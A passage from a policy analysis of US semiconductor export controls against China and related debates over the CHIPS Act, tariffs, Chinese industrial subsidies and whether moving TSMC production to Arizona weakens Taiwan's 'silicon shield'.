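A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. Export controls traditionally apply when a product crosses a border, but a customer in Beijing can train a model over the internet on a server in Malaysia, the Middle East or Virginia. Feith says China then gets the compute and most of the strategic benefit. The Biden administration restricted such access in its last days, but the Trump administration undid the restriction and had not replaced it when Feith testified.

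BIS closed much of this gap in November. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. The rule also applies if an operator starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips have arrived.

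The Remote Access Security Act would go further by bringing cloud access under export-control law. The November rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it does not seem to cover a server in Virginia whose chips never left the country. BIS can also weaken its rule more easily than it could an act of Congress. Castro, who writes for ITIF, accepts that remote access is a legitimate concern but warns that a broad law could create uncertainty for ordinary international cloud services.

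Chinese labs can also gain from American chips by copying the models trained on them. They send a model large numbers of questions and train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Feith called this mass theft and said the administration had done little beyond publishing a memo in April. The bill he supports would set up a process to identify foreign actors who do this and share information about them with American model owners.

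### Orders placed with outside fabs

A Chinese company without access to a good fab at home can design an AI chip and pay TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea to make it. The manufacturer sees the design but may not know who is behind the customer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. An April notice (BIS, 2026) describes the ways to do so, which involve chip designers or packaging companies that the agency has approved, or designers that meet set criteria.

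Feith warned in June that Chinese firms might still be able to place such orders. McGuire says BIS was not fully enforcing the Biden-era restrictions and that the November rule reimposed them. The rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to clear a chip from an unapproved designer, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This gap could matter a great deal because so much TSMC silicon has turned up in Huawei's AI chips.

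### The Entity List

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended in November 2025, would have automatically covered any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Feith says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

Without that rule, BIS has to add affiliates one at a time, and Feith said in June that 2026 was on track for the fewest additions in a decade. He suggested adding dozens of fabs that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei, as well as SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography machines. BIS had reportedly restricted dealings with one Chinese fab by sending private letters to suppliers. Feith thinks such letters are a poor substitute for public listings, which let every exporter see whom to avoid.

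A week after he testified, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to speed up Entity List decisions, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026). Faster procedures would help with a backlog of proposals but would not stop an administration from holding back listings for diplomatic reasons, as Feith says the administration did with the Affiliates Rule.

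### Chipmaking tools

Feith thinks chipmaking tools "may be the most important export-control issue of all." An AI chip adds to China's compute now but goes out of date within a few years, while a lithography machine can produce chips for much longer. A country with enough good machines can make its own AI chips, depend less on foreign suppliers and eventually compete with them for customers.

China still buys large quantities of chipmaking tools. American companies legally sell it some from plants abroad, and Japanese and Dutch companies sell it many more. US toolmakers lose sales when Washington blocks their machines and foreign competitors sell China similar ones.

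The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they didn't, Washington could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. McGuire says the act would ban the export of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. These machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon, and SMIC needs them to make advanced chips without EUV.

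Allied companies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The act would also restrict Tokyo Electron, so Feith is arguing against the interests of a Hudson donor. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to accept American limits on their exporters or argue with Washington about them.

Servicing may matter as much as new sales, because China already has many of these machines and they need spare parts and skilled engineers. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China, and Faisal reports that companies such as ASML would instead need American permission. The effect would depend on BIS's licensing policy, since it could refuse nearly every request or approve most of them.

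### Giving Congress a say over licences

Congress had no vote when BIS licensed the H200 and similar chips for China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and speed up exports to allies. Feith supports it partly because the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales.

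Castro says Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block a licence. The president could veto the resolution, so a determined administration could usually still approve a sale, but no longer quietly. The ban on Blackwells would bind the president more firmly while it lasted.

Nvidia fought a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025, and with White House support got it removed from that year's defence bill. The Senate put Overwatch into its version of this year's bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass all three measures by the end of the year.

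### Targeted enforcement or broader rules

The Megaspeed affair has strengthened calls for broader rules. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race. McGuire says the case is at the least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia, and thinks it shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies.

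Castro, by contrast, wants to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military through targeted enforcement. He thinks sweeping restrictions would hurt American chipmakers and help Beijing replace them, which it already wants to do. In November 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Castro also objects that Overwatch would expose sales to political uncertainty even when they met every existing export requirement.

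His approach suits smuggling cases, where investigators can identify and punish people who broke the law. It does less about cloud rental or sales to Aivres, because the sellers may have needed no licence. His warning about lost business in China is less pressing now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s there and told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. The broader rules could still be costly in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where legitimate buyers will have to wait for licences.

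Both approaches depend on BIS. Feith wants Congress to check whether the agency has enough staff, technical expertise, intelligence support and enforcement capacity. Other parts of the government seem to have doubts too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. That rule will let BIS ask who is behind a Singapore buyer before any chips leave, which it could not routinely do with Megaspeed. But it will also bring in many more applications, and officials did not list Megaspeed until November 2026, although they had reportedly found the boxes in Malaysia in 2024.

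## Subsidies, trade policy and Taiwan's factories

Several Hudson fellows have written more about how China funds its industries and where the United States gets its chips than about export licences. Export controls limit what China can buy, but they don't address either problem.

### Chips and Chinese mercantilism

Thomas Duesterberg sees technology as part of a longer contest with Chinese mercantilism, a policy of exporting as much as possible while protecting the home market. Duesterberg (2026) writes in *How the Chinese Economy Works* that Beijing sustains this policy by steering bank loans and subsidies towards favoured industries such as robotics, green energy and AI. He cites an International Monetary Fund working paper that put industrial subsidies at up to 4.4% of GDP, which he says is three times the level in the European Union.

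Chinese households bear much of the cost. They earn little on their savings but save heavily anyway, because pensions and health insurance are limited and the property crash has wiped out much of their wealth. Their spending is less than 40% of GDP, compared with 68% in the United States. Factories therefore produce more than people in China buy, and sell the rest abroad. China's trade surplus passed $1.2 trillion in 2025. Such a large surplus would normally raise the yuan's value and make Chinese exports more expensive. Beijing prevents this by making exporters sell nearly all their foreign currency to the central bank and by restricting how much money can leave the country.

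Duesterberg thinks this model is vulnerable because it needs foreign customers and money. In his 2023 testimony, he said that trade surpluses had supplied 21% to 25% of China's growth since the pandemic began, and that American holdings of Chinese shares and debt had tripled to $1.15 trillion between 2016 and 2020. He wanted the government to block American investment in Chinese technology where national security clearly required it, and to join the CPTPP, the successor to a Pacific trade pact that Washington had abandoned. By 2026 he was calling for tariffs coordinated with allies and suggesting that Washington could shut Chinese banks, perhaps even the central bank, out of the dollar payment system. He did not estimate what that would cost American importers.

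Neither the testimony nor the memo argues for chip controls or discusses the CHIPS Act. Duesterberg did call for tighter export controls in an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article about DeepSeek. He argued in *Is Chinese AI All It's Cracked up to Be?* that China's challenge in AI had "a shoddy foundation". He cited a report that Microsoft's research labs in China had helped train four of DeepSeek's key researchers. He also cited OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had used American models to train its own, and a reported Commerce Department investigation into DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips.

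The Hudson Institute's *Trade Policies to Counter China's Tech Challenge* (2025) lists the five steps he recommended. The first was to tighten export controls on technology and expertise related to AI or defence. The others were to restrict Chinese access to American finance, sanction Chinese banks, match Beijing's restrictions on American companies, and enlist allies. Chip controls are only part of the first step, and they would not have stopped Microsoft from training researchers or DeepSeek from copying American models.

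The overproduction argument applies poorly to AI chips. Huawei is still short of chips for its Chinese customers, so it has no surplus that other countries could keep out with tariffs. Trade pressure could still leave Beijing with less money for chip subsidies. But Duesterberg says that Beijing approves AI projects regardless of the expected return and puts industry well ahead of household welfare, so chips may be among the last things it cuts. His argument applies better to older, simpler chips, which China makes in large quantities.

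The United States also has less leverage on its own than it once did. According to a table in the 2023 testimony, China's trade surplus with the United States fell from 137% of its total surplus in 2012, when it ran a combined deficit with everyone else, to 44% in 2022. China has since found enough customers elsewhere to reach a record surplus despite American tariffs. Duesterberg therefore wants allies to join in, but he calls it an open question whether even concerted pressure would change Xi Jinping's mind.

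Duesterberg put part of his argument to a panel of China specialists at a Hudson event in September 2025, asking how China could pursue self-sufficiency while it needed foreign markets to make up for weak spending at home. According to the transcript, Hudson Institute's *Chokeholds and Choices* (2025), Gerard DiPippo of the RAND research organisation agreed that China relies too much on exports but denied that it lacks buying power. He said it is the world's second-largest consumer market and uses 70–75% of its manufacturing output at home. Cameron Johnson, a consultant who works in China, saw less of a contradiction. He thought Beijing mostly wants enough capacity that no foreign government can hurt it by cutting off supplies, and is happy to keep trading.

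### What the United States needs from China

Trade pressure can provoke retaliation. DiPippo told the panel that China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets during the 2025 trade war and had arguably fought the United States to a draw. Nadia Schadlow, another panellist, is mainly concerned with this kind of dependence on China. She said that when she worked on the 2017 National Security Strategy, one of its key questions was how the country could depend on a strategic competitor for most of its defence inputs. She added that officials had known about the problem with critical minerals for close to 30 years and had repeatedly identified it in reports.

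Schadlow thinks the government understands the problem well but has not decided how much to produce at home or which tools to use. She favours purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before anyone has built the factory. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, allows these as well as loans, loan guarantees and direct purchases. She said officials almost never used them, except during the pandemic, when guaranteed purchases helped bring vaccines into production quickly. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, credits the act with filling gaps in particular emergencies but says its record on lasting improvements is mixed.

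Johnson gave the panel an example of what happens without a committed buyer. More than a hundred American factories opened during the pandemic to make masks and other protective equipment, but only four were left because hospitals and other buyers had gone back to cheaper Chinese products. The most advanced chips are different because customers such as Apple and Nvidia already want everything TSMC can make. Purchase commitments would probably help more with older chips, circuit boards and materials, where a Chinese supplier can undercut a new American one.

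Schadlow said very little about chip controls. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had served on Biden's National Security Council, defended them on much the same grounds as Feith. He cited US government estimates that Huawei could make only about 200,000 of its AI chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about four times as many in 2025. Doshi also wanted the United States and its allies to combine their industries to match China's scale. Schadlow agreed this was necessary but worried that it would complicate a job Washington was already struggling to do alone.

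### The CHIPS Act and what came after it

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $52.7 billion to rebuild the American chip industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) divides this into $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, $11 billion for research and development, and $2.7 billion for other purposes. Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit, which is separate from that total.

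Jason Hsu thinks the act worked. In *Five Ways to Bolster the US Semiconductor Ecosystem Under the Trump Administration*, a 2025 Hudson Institute memo, he notes that in 2024 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $65 billion. He asks Congress to renew the tax credit and extend it to research, citing an estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby group, that each dollar of federal chip research adds $16.50 to GDP.

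Hsu describes other constraints besides money. When he wrote, TSMC had not broken ground on its third Arizona fab because it was still waiting for an air-quality permit. The United States also has too few engineers and technicians. Hsu recommends copying Taiwan's National Semiconductor Institute, a group of six universities, funded by industry and government, that took in 483 master's students and 80 doctoral students in 2022. He also praises a training programme sponsored by Micron and Tokyo Electron. His position on export controls is milder than Feith's. He wants clear rules that do not stop American companies from innovating, and he does not ask for tighter ones in the memo.

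President Trump has called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" and urged Congress to get rid of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* reports that his administration has cut funding for research and worker training while still giving priority to chip manufacturing. But in July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%, and a month later the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for largely with grants the company had not yet received.

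The administration has relied more on tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes TSMC's decision to raise its pledge to $165 billion largely to the threat of tariffs. The total may now be higher, since DIGITIMES's *TSMC, SK Hynix, Intel face AI chip and cash flow inflection* discussed an extra $100 billion pledge in July 2026. Under a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Another agreement, signed in February, commits Taiwan to align its chip export controls with the US foreign direct product rule.

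These pledges are far larger than the CHIPS Act, but they don't show that tariffs work better than subsidies. TSMC had committed $65 billion before Trump returned to office, and the AI boom gave it a commercial reason to expand anyway. Tariffs also have drawbacks that subsidies avoid. In *Tariffs, Trust, and the Reciprocal Trade Agreement*, published by Taiwan's Prospect Foundation, Liu (2026) warns that high duties on Taiwanese chips would make American manufacturing more expensive without creating the engineering skills that took Taiwan thirty years to build.

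The Chip EQUIP Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would stop companies that take federal chip subsidies from installing Chinese chipmaking tools in the subsidised fabs. Without such a rule, federal subsidies could help Chinese toolmakers win sales while Washington tries to keep better tools out of China. The rule would probably have little effect on the most advanced fabs, because they rely on machines that Chinese companies cannot yet match. Makers of older chips might have to give up a cheaper supplier.

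### What a fab leaves out

Bryan Clark objects that American efforts miss other parts of the supply chain, such as circuit boards and materials. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that new fabs would not make supplies much more secure unless the United States also made more of the materials they use and did more of the assembly, testing and packaging. The CHIPS Act lets officials pay for some of this, including chemical production and circuit boards.

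After a fab prints AI processors on a silicon wafer, a packaging plant joins them to high-bandwidth memory and mounts both on a base that connects them to the rest of the computer. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Phoenix. But Benard and Feith (2026), in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, pointed out that such wafers still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging that could not be done anywhere else. Amkor, an American packaging company, does not expect to start production at its planned Arizona plant until 2028.

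Alexander Benard, an investment executive and adjunct fellow at Hudson, and Feith call the Phoenix fabs "a down payment, not a solution." They think Taiwan's main advantage is that its fabs, packaging plants, suppliers and engineers are close together and can quickly fix problems and improve production. They expect that reproducing this elsewhere could take decades.

Feith repeated the argument at a Taipei forum in June. According to the Taipei Times (2026), he dismissed rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months. He wanted companies to move production faster and to include packaging, circuit boards and older chips. Otherwise, he said, China could use its control of older chips to coerce other countries, as it had with rare earths.

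### Does moving production weaken Taiwan's protection?

Many people in Taiwan believe the island's chip industry helps protect it from a Chinese attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. China and the United States both need Taiwanese chips, so China has a reason not to invade and the United States has a reason to defend the island. When TSMC announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona in March 2025, opposition Kuomintang politicians objected. Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025) quotes Fu Kun-chi, the party's chief whip, asking where Taiwan's security would be if TSMC became "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". Former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company to Trump.

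Before that deal, the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh, the former TSMC vice president Burn Lin and several colleagues had made a more detailed case in *How America's CHIPS Act hurts Taiwan* (The Jordan Times, 2024). They argued that American subsidies could distract TSMC's managers, reduce investment in Taiwan and eventually cost the company its technical lead. They doubted that the Phoenix fabs could succeed, because after 25 years TSMC's older plant in Washington state still had costs 50% above those in Taiwan. They preferred that the United States commit to defending Taiwan and help build capacity in countries such as Japan.

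The Phoenix plant was producing Blackwell wafers by October 2025, a better result than they expected, though their warning about costs could still prove right. In a March 2025 episode of the podcast *China Insider*, Yu said that the Arizona plant had no labour or quality problems, which he credited to TSMC's hiring of military veterans. He gave no figures, and Michigan Public reported difficulties there in reconciling TSMC's management style with American labour practices.

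Miles Yu called the critics of the investment "totally wrong". He argued that TSMC alone does not deter China and, without American and Taiwanese military protection, is an "invitation for invasion". He thinks the investment ties the two economies together, so that a threat to Taiwan also threatens American interests. Later in the podcast he attacked Fu for leading 16 legislators to Beijing. The trip may be relevant to Fu's motives, but criticizing it doesn't answer Fu's question, which people outside his party have also asked.

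Hsu told NPR, "Without U.S. security guarantees or commitments, there's no shield." He advised making advanced chips in the United States for customers such as Apple and Nvidia but keeping the newest generations in Taiwan, so that Taipei always has "one more card to play". TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also promised that the most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan.

Some Taiwanese specialists doubt that chips affect Beijing's decision whether to invade at all. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* quotes Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at the Academia Sinica, as saying that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride, "not for TSMC". If he is right, the shield can work only by giving Washington a reason to defend Taiwan. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) warns that economic dependence does not automatically produce a reliable military commitment, and that a dependent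 country may look for other suppliers instead.

Yu and Hsu have good grounds for saying that chips cannot protect Taiwan without American support. Yu is less convincing when he says that building fabs in Arizona will strengthen that support. The investment may win goodwill in Washington and give more American companies a stake in TSMC, but a complete supply chain in the United States would remove one of the main American reasons to defend the island.

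Feith's position has the same difficulty. He and Benard write that Taiwan's autonomy will be indispensable until America can reproduce the island's fabs, packaging and suppliers, and he wants America to reproduce them faster. Success would weaken this argument for defending Taiwan. His other reasons, including Taiwan's democracy and American credibility, would still apply if America made all its own chips.

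For now the conflict is mostly theoretical. The Stimson Center thinks that American fabs are unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future or even keep up with rising demand. A January 2026 commentary in the Taipei Times describes TSMC's American fabs as extra capacity for a growing market, not a departure from Taiwan. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told the June forum that Taiwan's chip industry was doing better than ever. He said that anyone who thought the United States was hollowing it out had not visited Hsinchu or Tainan, two of its main centres, for a very long time.

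The risk will grow if Washington keeps asking for more. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States and has spoken of making America self-sufficient in chips. Hsu's plan allows a large transfer as long as the newest technology stays in Taiwan, but TSMC's $165 billion programme already includes a research and development centre in Arizona. Feith told the Taipei forum that Taiwan should also spend more on its own defence, especially on drones and other relatively cheap weapons, which would help protect the island wherever TSMC builds its next fab.
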